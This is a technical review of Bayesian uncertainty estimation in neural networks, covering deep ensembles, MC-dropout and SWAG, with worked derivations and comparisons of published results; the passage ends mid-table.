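The model-combination objection goes back to Minka's *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002). Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads weight over several only because nobody yet knows which one. In Minka's example, a point on a plane belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles, and each circle is one hypothesis. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly, but Bayesian averaging puts more and more weight on the circle that fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as data accumulate. Even if two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second eventually gets all the weight.

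Lakshminarayanan and colleagues classify their method as voting, and suggest that this helps when no single network of the chosen design is correct. Wilson and Izmailov disagree. They say that because all the members share one design, they converge on a single solution as data accumulate and the posterior narrows to it.

This works if enough data would lead every run to the same function. But if some runs get stuck in slightly worse minima, the ensemble still weights them equally however much data there is, while their posterior weight goes to zero. The ensemble is then like the equal vote in Minka's example, and it may well predict better than the posterior. Minka also describes a Bayesian way to get the same benefit, which is to average over hypotheses that are each a possible combination of the models. In his circles example, this average converges to the equal vote.

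Adding more networks doesn't make a deep ensemble converge to the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov point out that nearly all variational methods, which fit a simple distribution to the posterior, also don't converge to it, and neither does the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at one of its peaks. Markov chain methods can converge in principle, but on large networks people stop them long before that point. This is a good argument against calling those methods Bayesian while denying the name to ensembles. It is less useful for deciding how far to trust an ensemble's probabilities, because training more networks doesn't show how far the ensemble is from the posterior.

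Ensembles look worst when the loss has a single lowest point, because every run ends there and the members agree completely however wide the posterior is. Wilson and Izmailov concede that an ensemble is often a silly approximation in that case, but argue that real networks have many more basins than retraining will find. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, are more worried. They cite evidence that an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single network as the number of weights grows, and suggest that bigger networks have fewer separate local minima for the members to end in.

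### A case where the average is exact

A single basin does no harm if its floor is flat in the right directions. Take a model with two weights and output f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 3, and there is no noise. The loss is ½(w₁ − 3)², so a step of gradient descent is

w₁ ← w₁ − α(w₁ − 3),  w₂ ← w₂.

With a step size between 0 and 2, w₁ converges to 3 from any start. The second weight never changes, because the example contains no information about it.

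If we draw both starting weights from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s and use the same Gaussian as the prior, the posterior fixes w₁ at 3 and leaves w₂ with its prior distribution. The trained weights have exactly this distribution, so each trained model is a draw from the posterior, and the ensemble is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of the predictive integral.

At the new input (1, 2), the prediction is 3 + 2w₂, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2s. The initial scale s acts as the prior scale, so shrinking it from 1 to 0.1 to make training more stable also makes the ensemble more confident, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.2 without any new data.

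In the same example, using a penalty as the prior removes the correct uncertainty about w₂ from the ensemble. If we add the usual penalty ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, gradient descent pulls w₂ to zero in every run, so all the members become identical even though the data don't constrain w₂. The sample-then-optimise method avoids this by pulling each member towards its own random draw instead of towards zero.

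The same argument works for any linear model with more weights than data. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, assumed independent, and let Y be the vector of answers. Gradient descent on squared error can only move the weights along combinations of the training inputs, so it ends at

w = w₀ + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(Y − Φw₀).

If w₀ comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance s²I, then w has mean Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y and covariance s²(I − Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φ). Conditioning the Gaussian for w₀ on Φw₀ = Y gives a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so the two distributions are identical.

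Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this idea in "Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models" at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that their method is equivalent to a closed formula that turns a prior draw into a posterior draw. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* traces the method for noisy data to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

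### Very wide networks

The exact result holds only if the prior has the same spread in every direction. Suppose w₁ starts with standard deviation 1 and w₂ with standard deviation 2, and the only training example is x = (1, 1) with y = 0. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so training from (u, v) ends with w₁ = (u − v)/2, which has variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Bayes' rule would change w₂, the more uncertain weight, four times as much as w₁, which gives w₁ a posterior variance of 0.8.

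Very wide networks have the same mismatch between their starting covariance and the one that governs training. He and colleagues prove that the plain ensemble's spread lies between those of two posteriors. The narrower one takes its prior from the starting functions, and an ensemble samples from it if only the last layer trains. The wider one uses the training covariance as its prior. An ensemble of wide networks is therefore underconfident relative to the narrower posterior and overconfident relative to the wider one. The two-weight example has the same ordering. If both weights had a prior standard deviation of 2, the posterior variance of w₁ would be 2, and the ensemble's 1.25 lies between 0.8 and 2.

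He and colleagues target the wider posterior. Before training a network with starting weights θ₀, they draw a second set of random weights, set its last layer to zero and call the result θ*. They then add to the network's output the fixed function

δ(x) = ∇_θ f(x, θ₀) · θ*.

This costs very little extra computation.

The correction helped most on unfamiliar inputs. He et al. trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every answer on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the corrected ensembles' error was more than 15% lower than that of plain ones, while their error on digits alone was about 0.2% higher. When predicting flight delays, the corrected ensembles were slightly worse for flights soon after the training period and better for later ones. On CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers,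 the two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference in how error varied with confidence.

The theory assumes squared error, so He and colleagues handle classification by fitting the class labels as numbers and tuning their scale. They found that this tuning could trade performance on familiar images against performance on unfamiliar ones. Their infinite-width limit counts against the idea that ensembles of large networks must collapse, since infinitely wide members still disagree away from the training data.

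### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, make a much stronger claim: deep ensembles compute an exact Bayesian average, for networks of any width. Their method is to let the data choose the prior, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. Here the chosen prior π is the one that gives the observed data the highest probability,

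p_π(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) π(θ) dθ.

This integral is an average of likelihoods, so it can't exceed the highest likelihood that any setting of the weights achieves. It reaches that value only if π puts all its probability on settings that maximise the likelihood. The likelihood is the same at all of those settings, so multiplying π by it and renormalising gives a posterior equal to the prior. An ensemble of M perfectly trained networks puts probability 1/M on each of M maximisers, so it is one of the priors that maximise the integral, and its posterior is the same ensemble.

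The full proof uses the objective from variational inference, with a candidate posterior q:

E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q‖π).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The first term is largest when q puts all its probability on maximisers, and the second is zero when π = q.

The mathematics is right, but it proves very little about uncertainty, because any distribution over the maximisers qualifies. In the two-basin example, the two floors are equally deep, so the probability could all go on A, all on B, or be split between them in any proportion. The "exact Bayesian" prediction could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. A single trained network also qualifies, as a prior with all its mass on one point, even though it has no epistemic uncertainty, so the theorem can't explain why five networks beat one on ImageNet.

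Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that there are infinitely many optimal priors, that the theorem doesn't identify the one with the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors are arguably too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. The theorem also requires every member to reach the maximum exactly. Real runs stop at slightly different losses, so their likelihoods differ and Bayes' rule no longer gives the members equal weights. A classifier that fits its training set perfectly can usually raise the likelihood further by scaling up its outputs, so there may be no maximum unless something bounds the network's weights.

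Wild and colleagues arrive at the same freedom from another direction. They replace the search for one good setting of the weights with a search for a distribution Q over weights that minimises

∫ ℓ(θ) dQ(θ) + λ D(Q, P),

where ℓ is the training loss, P is a reference distribution and D measures how far Q is from P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, the unique minimiser is the posterior with prior P. A plain deep ensemble corresponds to λ = 0. Without the second term, if two settings of the weights are equally good, every mixture of them is a minimiser.

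The starting distribution then determines the ensemble's mixture, so a plain ensemble weights each minimum by the fraction of starting points that lead to it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say this does not contradict their own theorem, because they choose their prior using the data, whereas Wild and colleagues fix theirs in advance.

### Pushing the members apart

D'Angelo and Fortuin try to restore the missing term by training the members together. Each network moves uphill on the log posterior and away from the other networks:

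wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [ ∇ log p(wᵢ|D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ].

The kernel k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h) is close to 1 when two networks have similar weights and close to 0 when their weights are far apart. The first term alone would train an ordinary ensemble. The second estimates the slope of the log density of the members, so it pushes them apart most strongly where they are crowded together. The two terms balance when the members are distributed like the posterior, and D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the ensemble converges to the posterior as the number of members goes to infinity.

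Practical ensembles are far from that limit. Ten networks are too few to estimate a density over millions of weights well. The kernel is also nearly zero between networks in distant basins, so with few members the repulsion probably does little to correct how many end up in each basin.

Distance between weights can also be misleading. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so two networks can be far apart and still make identical predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also try repulsion between the networks' outputs on a batch of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression problem, this version came close to a reference posterior. Plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were both too confident in the gap between two clusters of data. In Wilson and Izmailov's similar problem, a plain ensemble of 50 networks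 handled the gap well, so the result seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

The benefits were mixed on images. D'Angelo and Fortuin used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs for models trained on pictures of clothing, and house numbers for models trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC figures below use the entropy of the averaged prediction.

| Ensemble | Clothing: NLL | Clothing: AUROC | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: NLL | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
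|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.129 | 0.958 | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 |
| Repulsion between weights | 0.128 | 0.960 | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.838 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 0.125 | 0.971 | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.791 |

Repulsion between outputs gave the best results on clothing and the worst on CIFAR-10. D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improve on standard ensembles in accuracy and diversity, but their CIFAR-10 figures contradict this. When they used disagreement between members instead of entropy to detect the house numbers, repulsion between outputs scored 0.758 against the plain ensemble's 0.736, but the plain ensemble's entropy was a better detector than disagreement in either ensemble.

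*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists later versions of repulsion that act on a network's internal features and on the gradients of its output with respect to its input. Wild and colleagues derive another version by choosing a different distance D in their objective, and prove that it converges to a unique minimiser as the number of networks and the training time go to infinity. That minimiser is generally not the ordinary Bayesian posterior, because D is not the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

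## MC-dropout: averaging over random masks

MC-dropout requires only one training run, while a deep ensemble of five networks requires five. During training, dropout multiplies each hidden unit's output by a random 0 or 1, drawing new values for every example, which makes the units less dependent on one another. A mask is one full set of these zeros and ones. People normally switch dropout off after training and predict with the whole network, but MC-dropout keeps it on and averages the predictions from T forward passes, each with a new random mask.

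Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argue in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that dropout training is already a form of approximate Bayesian inference. If so, anyone with a dropout network can estimate its uncertainty just by running extra forward passes with dropout left on.

### From Bayes' rule to the dropout loss

Let M be the trained weight matrix of a layer, and let a mask keep each input to that layer with probability p, so that the dropout rate is 1 − p. A random draw of the layer's weights is then

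W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

Write ω for the random matrices of all the layers and q(ω) for their distribution. Gal and Ghahramani use q(ω) as a stand-in for the posterior and look for the matrices M that bring it closest, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y|X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω)‖p(ω)),

where X and Y are the training inputs and answers and p(ω) is the prior.

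The integral is the average misfit over all masks. One random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and dropout training computes exactly that. For a Gaussian prior with variance 1/l² on each weight, the divergence is approximately (pl²/2)‖M‖² plus terms that don't depend on M. (The biases add a similar term.) If the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, dividing everything by Nτ gives

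(1/N) Σₙ ½‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + (pl²/(2Nτ)) ‖M‖²,

where N is the number of training examples and ŷₙ is the output under the mask drawn for example n. This is the usual dropout loss with weight decay, a penalty λ‖M‖² on large weights, provided that λ = pl²/(2Nτ).

Turned round, the same identity gives the noise level that a given amount of weight decay implies:

τ = pl²/(2Nλ).

For a single output, the predictive variance is then

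1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)².

The term 1/τ is the aleatoric part. The rest is the variance of the T outputs, which serves as the epistemic part.

The noise term, 1/τ, is easy to get wrong because it depends on the number of training examples, N. With p = 0.9, l = 1, λ = 0.001 and 450 training examples, 1/τ is 1. With 4,500 examples and the same λ, it is 10, although the data are no noisier. Keeping the prior and the noise level fixed requires reducing λ in proportion to 1/N. With no weight decay, as in Farina and colleagues' regression tests, 1/τ is zero and all the variance has to come from the masks.

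Gal and Ghahramani state their result in terms of a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several random functions. Once they approximate it with a finite number of hidden units, the model is a neural network with Gaussian priors on its weights. They call dropout "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of this model. The approximation isn't necessarily good, because training searches only among q(ω) of the mask type, and even the best of these may be poor.

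Their first demonstration used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The network had rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far beyond the training data, ordinary dropout gave an absurd prediction with high confidence. With MC-dropout, the network's prediction was still absurd but had a wide uncertainty band. For a network with tanh units, whose outputs level off, they drew the band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easier to see.

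### The undefined divergence

One step of the derivation fails as written because the divergence between q(ω) and the Gaussian prior is undefined. q(ω) puts all its probability on a finite set of points, and the prior gives any such set a probability of zero. In a separate appendix, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) replace each point with a Gaussian of small width σ. The divergence is then defined, but it grows without limit as σ shrinks.

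Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, prove that this repair works, at least for training. As σ shrinks, the divergence splits into a part that goes to infinity but is the same for every M, and a finite part, E_q[log(q/p)], which they call the quasi-KL divergence. The infinite part does not affect the gradient, so dropout training has a well-defined objective. They also show that another fix, rounding the prior to a fine grid, leads to the same limit.

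However, the repair loses the lower bound on the log probability of the data that ordinary variational inference gives. People use that bound to choose a prior, and using the quasi-KL version instead can favour whatever the masks happen to fit best. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why people usually have to tune dropout's prior on held-out data.

They also prove that the posterior can be improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, in a different method called Gaussian dropout. This method multiplies units by Gaussian noise instead of zeros and ones, and its Bayesian version uses the prior p(w) = C/|w|, which has infinite mass near w = 0. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) had already shown that if the likelihood is continuous and above zero there, the posterior has infinite mass too. Gal and Ghahramani use an ordinary Gaussian prior, so the objection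 doesn't apply to MC-dropout.

### Masks as a family of models

Farina and colleagues don't need the divergence. In their account, each mask ω turns a weight vector θ into a different model with weights θ ⊙ ω, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With d weights there are 2^d masks, and MC-dropout averages over this finite family:

Σ_ω p(y|x, θ ⊙ ω) p(ω).

They describe this as averaging over the choice of model, and explain that different models have different loss surfaces and so may lead training to different solutions. But that describes training a separate network under each mask. In their own appendix, the final weights are

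A_h^t(θ₀) ⊙ ω,

which means training once and applying the mask afterwards. Practice follows the appendix. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, uses one fixed set of trained weights in all N passes and changes only the mask.

The difference matters even in a tiny network. Suppose the data follow y = 2x exactly, and two hidden units each pass x to the output, so the network computes (z₁m₁ + z₂m₂)x. With a keep probability of 0.9, squared loss and no weight decay, dropout training sets the weights z₁ and z₂ to about 1.05 each. The outputs at x = 1 are then as follows.

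| Units kept | Probability | Output with the shared weights | Output of a network trained under that mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 2.11 | 2 |
| One | 0.18 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

MC-dropout gives a mean of 1.89 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Separate networks would give a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because a network trained with one unit learns a weight of 2 for it. Bayes' rule would also rule out the model with no units, which can't produce the data, so the prediction would be exactly 2. So most of MC-dropout's spread here arises because the remaining weight doesn't adjust when the other unit is dropped, and has little to do with uncertainty about the right model.

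MC-dropout also doesn't average over training randomness as a deep ensemble does. Training again with a different random start or different masks would produce different weights M. The masks used at prediction time are drawn independently of training, so they give no information about the weights another run would have produced.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) similarly interprets dropout as a modified Bayesian model in which every weight has an on-off switch. MC-dropout fixes the weights at a single value and draws the switches from their prior. This is the same mistake as weighting model families by p(F) instead of p(F|D).

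They also object that MC-dropout gives the true model zero probability. They fitted a curve made of ten bumps, so MC-dropout could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 curves, and none was the true one. This is correct but not a serious problem, because a thousand exact posterior samples would almost certainly miss the true weights too, and their average could still be excellent. A better objection is that MC-dropout makes all 1,024 weight vectors by setting entries of a single vector to zero. Their positions therefore depend on the coordinate axes rather than the shape of the posterior, and q has many separate peaks even when the posterior has one.

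*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 thesis, gives a partial reply. It considers a spike-and-slab prior, under which each row of weights is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise comes from a Gaussian. After some simplifications, the best approximating distribution also has a spike at zero and a Gaussian component, and shrinking the Gaussian to a point gives masks like dropout's. So the masks aren't entirely arbitrary, but in this derivation the chance that a row is zero depends on the data, while ordinary dropout fixes it in advance. Gal suggests that trying several dropout rates mimics the data-dependent version to some extent.

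### Why more data need not reduce the spread

Reduce the example to one unit with weight m, and keep the data on the line y = 2x. The expected squared loss at an input x is

x² [0.9(2 − m)² + 0.1 · 2²].

The second term doesn't depend on m, so the fitted weight is 2. At x = 1 the network outputs 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. Neither value depends on the number of training points.

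Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. With a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since real data don't arrive as exact copies. One could also object to the fixed penalty, because Gal and Ghahramani's identity requires λ to fall as N grows.

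But reducing λ doesn't help here. In this example, the weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and every training point is x = 1, y = 2. *Deep Insights* solves dropout exactly for linear models, and with one weight its solution equals the posterior mean, 2N/(N + 1). The table compares the two predictions at x = 1, without the noise term.

| Training points | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | MC-dropout mean | MC-dropout standard deviation |
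|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 0.59 |
| 9,999 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

As the amount of data increases, MC-dropout's spread goes from less than half the correct value to sixty times it. The spread itself grows because the prior pulls the weight towards zero less and less.

Osband and colleagues care about this because they study reinforcement learning, where a program has to decide which actions to try. It should look for actions with high epistemic uncertainty rather than high aleatoric uncertainty. The spread of 0.6 measures neither, since the data have no noise and the slope is obvious after a few points.

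The spread does depend on the network and the dropout rate. Using 100 identical units instead of one reduces the standard deviation from 0.6 to about 0.07, for any amount of data. With one unit, raising the dropout rate from 8% to 18% increases the standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.77.

That range of rates comes from *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), which cites Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation of dropout. The paper searches over dropout rates, finds the best accuracy between 8% and 18%, and uses the most accurate setting, 12.5%. Choosing a classifier by accuracy is sensible, but accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so it is a weak guide to how wide the uncertainty should be.

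### Gaps between clusters of data

A posterior should usually be wider between two clusters of data than inside them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that MC-dropout can't do this in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, if the masks leave the inputs alone. The variance of the output is

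Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b),

where wᵢ is the output weight of unit i, b is the output bias, and aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input. Each squared term is flat on one side and rises like half a parabola on the other, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The variance at a point between two clusters therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters. If the network is confident at both, it has to be confident in the gap.

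The proof holds for any weights and any dropout rate, so better training can't fix the problem. The Bayesian model isn't at fault either. Foong and colleagues ran a long Markov chain simulation for a network with 50 hidden units and compared it with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. The two sets of predictions nearly matched, and both were clearly less certain in the gap.

The theorem doesn't hold for deeper networks. With two hidden layers, some dropout network can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired. This fails if the masks also drop inputs, because when they drop every input, the network gives the same output everywhere and so can't be confident about different answers at two places. But training doesn't seem to find the networks that match well. Between the clusters, MC-dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small,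 and extra layers didn't help. When Foong and colleagues started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, further training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

They then tested how much this hurts performance in practice, using a 14-dimensional ship-propulsion dataset. Each model started with five labelled points and chose 50 more, each time taking the point with the highest predictive variance. The numbers are root-mean-square errors on held-out data, where always predicting zero would score about 1.

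| Hidden layers | MC-dropout, chosen points | MC-dropout, random points | Exact inference, chosen points | Exact inference, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by MC-dropout's uncertainty did about three times worse than choosing them at random. The gap theorem explains only part of this. MC-dropout missed many clusters because its uncertainty stayed high in clusters it had already sampled heavily, which looks like the constant-spread problem again.

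*Deep Insights* takes the milder view that the shape of the uncertainty depends heavily on the type of unit and the prior, and seems less affected by the choice of q. But its evidence comes from comparing dropout with similar kinds of random noise, and those methods could easily agree with one another while all differing from the posterior.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) also found the problem in networks with two hidden layers. They fitted models to 15, 50 and 150 points from a wavy curve with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled by Markov chain both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while MC-dropout's uncertainty band had nearly the same width everywhere. The same thing happened in two dimensions, where MC-dropout's predictions were badly wrong inside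 a hole in the data but no less confident. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the dropout networks used rectified linear units and the Bayesian network used tanh. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

The wide band in the carbon dioxide experiment, which may seem to contradict these results, is probably due partly to distance from zero. In the one-weight example, the standard deviation at input x is 0.6|x|, so it grows with distance from zero whether or not there are data nearby. Gal and Ghahramani centred their data, so a point far from the data was also far from zero. This effect would not widen the band in a gap in the middle of the data.

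Training from several random starts did help. Across four of Djupskås and colleagues' runs, the width of the band followed much the same pattern, but the fitted curves differed, with mean squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33. Pooling the predictions from different starts gave a band that widened in the gap and at the ends, much like the Bayesian bands, and training without dropout brought its shape even closer to theirs. The useful variation therefore came from the random starts, as in a deep ensemble, and a single MC-dropout network doesn't capture it.

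### Learning the dropout rate

If a fixed rate causes the constant spread, the obvious repair is to let the data set the rate. The variational objective already depends on p, through a term that people normally drop as a constant. For a layer with K inputs, the average loss gains the term

−(K/N) · H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy term favours a dropout rate of one half, especially in large layers, while fitting the data generally favours less dropout. As N grows, the entropy term has less influence, so the rate should fall. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression with unlimited data the best rate is zero, and the dropout distribution then collapses to a point, as the posterior does.

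Gradient descent can't adjust p directly, because a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces the entry with a number between 0 and 1,

z = sigmoid((log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u))/t),

where u is uniform between 0 and 1 and t is a small temperature. The sigmoid squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and as t shrinks, z becomes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since z changes smoothly with p, gradient descent can learn the rate along with the weights. This saves an expensive search, and it matters most in reinforcement learning, where the right rate changes as data come in.

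A learned rate does shrink the spread, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the one-weight example with the Gaussian prior, the optimal keep probability satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = 2N²/(N + 1).

With one training point, p is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.44, against 0.71 for the posterior. With nine points, the chance of dropping the weight is about one in eleven million, and the standard deviation is 0.0005, against 0.32 for the posterior. The learned rate therefore leaves almost no uncertainty, whereas a fixed rate left far too much. This is an extreme case because dropping the only weight ruins the fit. In a wide layer with redundant units, the learned dropout rate would fall more slowly as data is added. Still, the example supports Osband and colleagues' criticism that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee about its error relative to exact inference.

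Optimizing the objective can also give a bad dropout rate. *Deep Insights* compares the objective with test log-likelihood in networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. When the assumed noise variance was 1/50, the two mostly agreed. When it was 1/10, the objective was better with half the units dropped than with none, although dropping them made the test predictions worse. The two agreed again with a thousand times as much data, which fits the idea that the entropy term had been too strong for the smaller dataset. Gal offers another possible explanation, that p is part of the model rather than the approximation. Changing p would then change the posterior that q is meant to match, so a better objective value would no longer mean a closer approximation.

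## SWAG: averaging over the steps of one training run

To fit SWAG's Gaussian, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and continue at a constant, fairly high learning rate, which keeps the weights moving. After each pass through the training data they take a snapshot θᵢ of the weights. The centre of the Gaussian is the average of the T snapshots,

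θ̄ = (1/T) Σᵢ θᵢ.

Using the single network with these averaged weights is an older method called stochastic weight averaging (SWA).

SWAG adds a covariance with two parts. The diagonal part, Σ_diag, holds the variance of each weight on its own, which is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. The low-rank part records how weights move together. It stores the deviations of the last K snapshots from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D, usually with K = 20. The covariance is

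Σ = ½ [Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K − 1)],

with the factor of one half because each part already contains the variance of every weight. To draw a new network, compute

θ = θ̄ + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂,

where z₁ contains one standard Gaussian number per weight and z₂ contains K of them. This avoids ever building the full covariance matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

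Mixing the two parts weakens correlations between weights. Suppose two weights always move together and each has variance 1. Their correlation is 1 across the snapshots but only 0.5 under SWAG. Their difference is the same in every snapshot but has variance 1 across SWAG's samples, so a prediction that depends only on this difference can vary between samples even though it is the same for every snapshot.

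Many image networks also need a correction after each draw. Their batch-normalisation layers rescale each unit's output using a mean and variance recorded during training, and those values are wrong for newly drawn weights. Maddox and colleagues recompute them from the training data for every sample, using a random tenth of the data on ImageNet. Skipping this step made the NLL significantly worse. They usually draw 30 samples, and people still use a similar procedure. For example, *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* (2026) describes 40 extra passes with one snapshot each, followed by 30 draws.

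The most literal version of Farina and colleagues' average over late training steps would skip the Gaussian and average the snapshots' predictions directly. Maddox and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. With VGG-16, an older network design, the snapshots did better than SWAG, with an NLL of 0.898 against 0.948. With the larger WideResNet, the snapshots did much worse, at 0.766 against 0.608. A single SWA network of that design had an NLL of 0.668, so much of SWAG's advantage there probably comes from centring its samples on the averaged weights, which has little to do with how well it approximates an average over steps.

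### Why the weights keep moving

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) provides the theory behind SWAG. Near a minimum, the gradient moves the weights towards the minimum, while the randomness of the batches moves them away. With a constant learning rate, the two effects eventually balance, and the weights keep moving but follow a fixed distribution, called the stationary distribution of SGD. Mandt and colleagues propose choosing the learning rate so that this distribution resembles the posterior.

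The cloud of weights that SGD visits is Gaussian under four assumptions: the gradient noise is Gaussian, its covariance is the same everywhere in the cloud, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is a quadratic bowl.

The variance is easy to derive for one weight, even without treating the steps as continuous. Let the loss be ½aθ², where a is the curvature, and let the batch gradient be aθ + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance c. A step with learning rate η gives

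θ ← (1 − ηa)θ − ηξ.

Once the cloud has settled, another step leaves its variance V unchanged, so

V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²c,

and therefore

V = ηc / (a(2 − ηa)).

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that with Gaussian noise the weight's distribution converges to a Gaussian with exactly this variance whenever ηa is between 0 and 2. The posterior has a different variance, 1/(Na), because the log posterior is −N times the average loss, where N is the number of data points.

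Suppose the curvature is 1, the dataset has 1,000 points, and each batch of 100 is drawn afresh from the whole dataset. If the gradient on a single example has variance 1, then c = 1/100 = 0.01. The posterior variance is 0.001.

| Learning rate | Variance of the cloud | Cloud variance ÷ posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00053 | 0.53 |
| 0.18 | 0.00099 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.00111 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00333 | 3.33 |
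| 1 | 0.01000 | 10.00 |

The two match only at a learning rate of about 0.18. Mandt and colleagues' formula for the best rate gives 0.2 because it leaves out the size of the individual steps.

The formula for V doesn't contain N. With 10,000 data points the posterior variance falls to 0.0001, but at a learning rate of 0.18 the cloud's variance doesn't change, so it is now ten times too large. Matching the posterior again would require cutting the learning rate to about 0.02. A fixed learning rate therefore has much the same defect as a fixed dropout rate.

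Batch size and momentum also change the scale. Doubling the batch size halves c and therefore the cloud's variance. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, makes the cloud larger without changing its shape. When that fraction is 0.9, a common setting, and the learning rate is small, the variance is about ten times as large as without momentum.

### One learning rate for every direction

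With many weights, the learning rate can fix the overall size of the cloud, but its shape depends on the noise. Suppose there is a steep direction with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.01. The posterior is 100 times wider in variance along the flat direction, because the data say less about it. At a learning rate of 0.18, the cloud looks like this:

| Direction | Posterior variance | Cloud, equal noise in both directions | Cloud, noise proportional to curvature |
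|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Flat | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.0009 |

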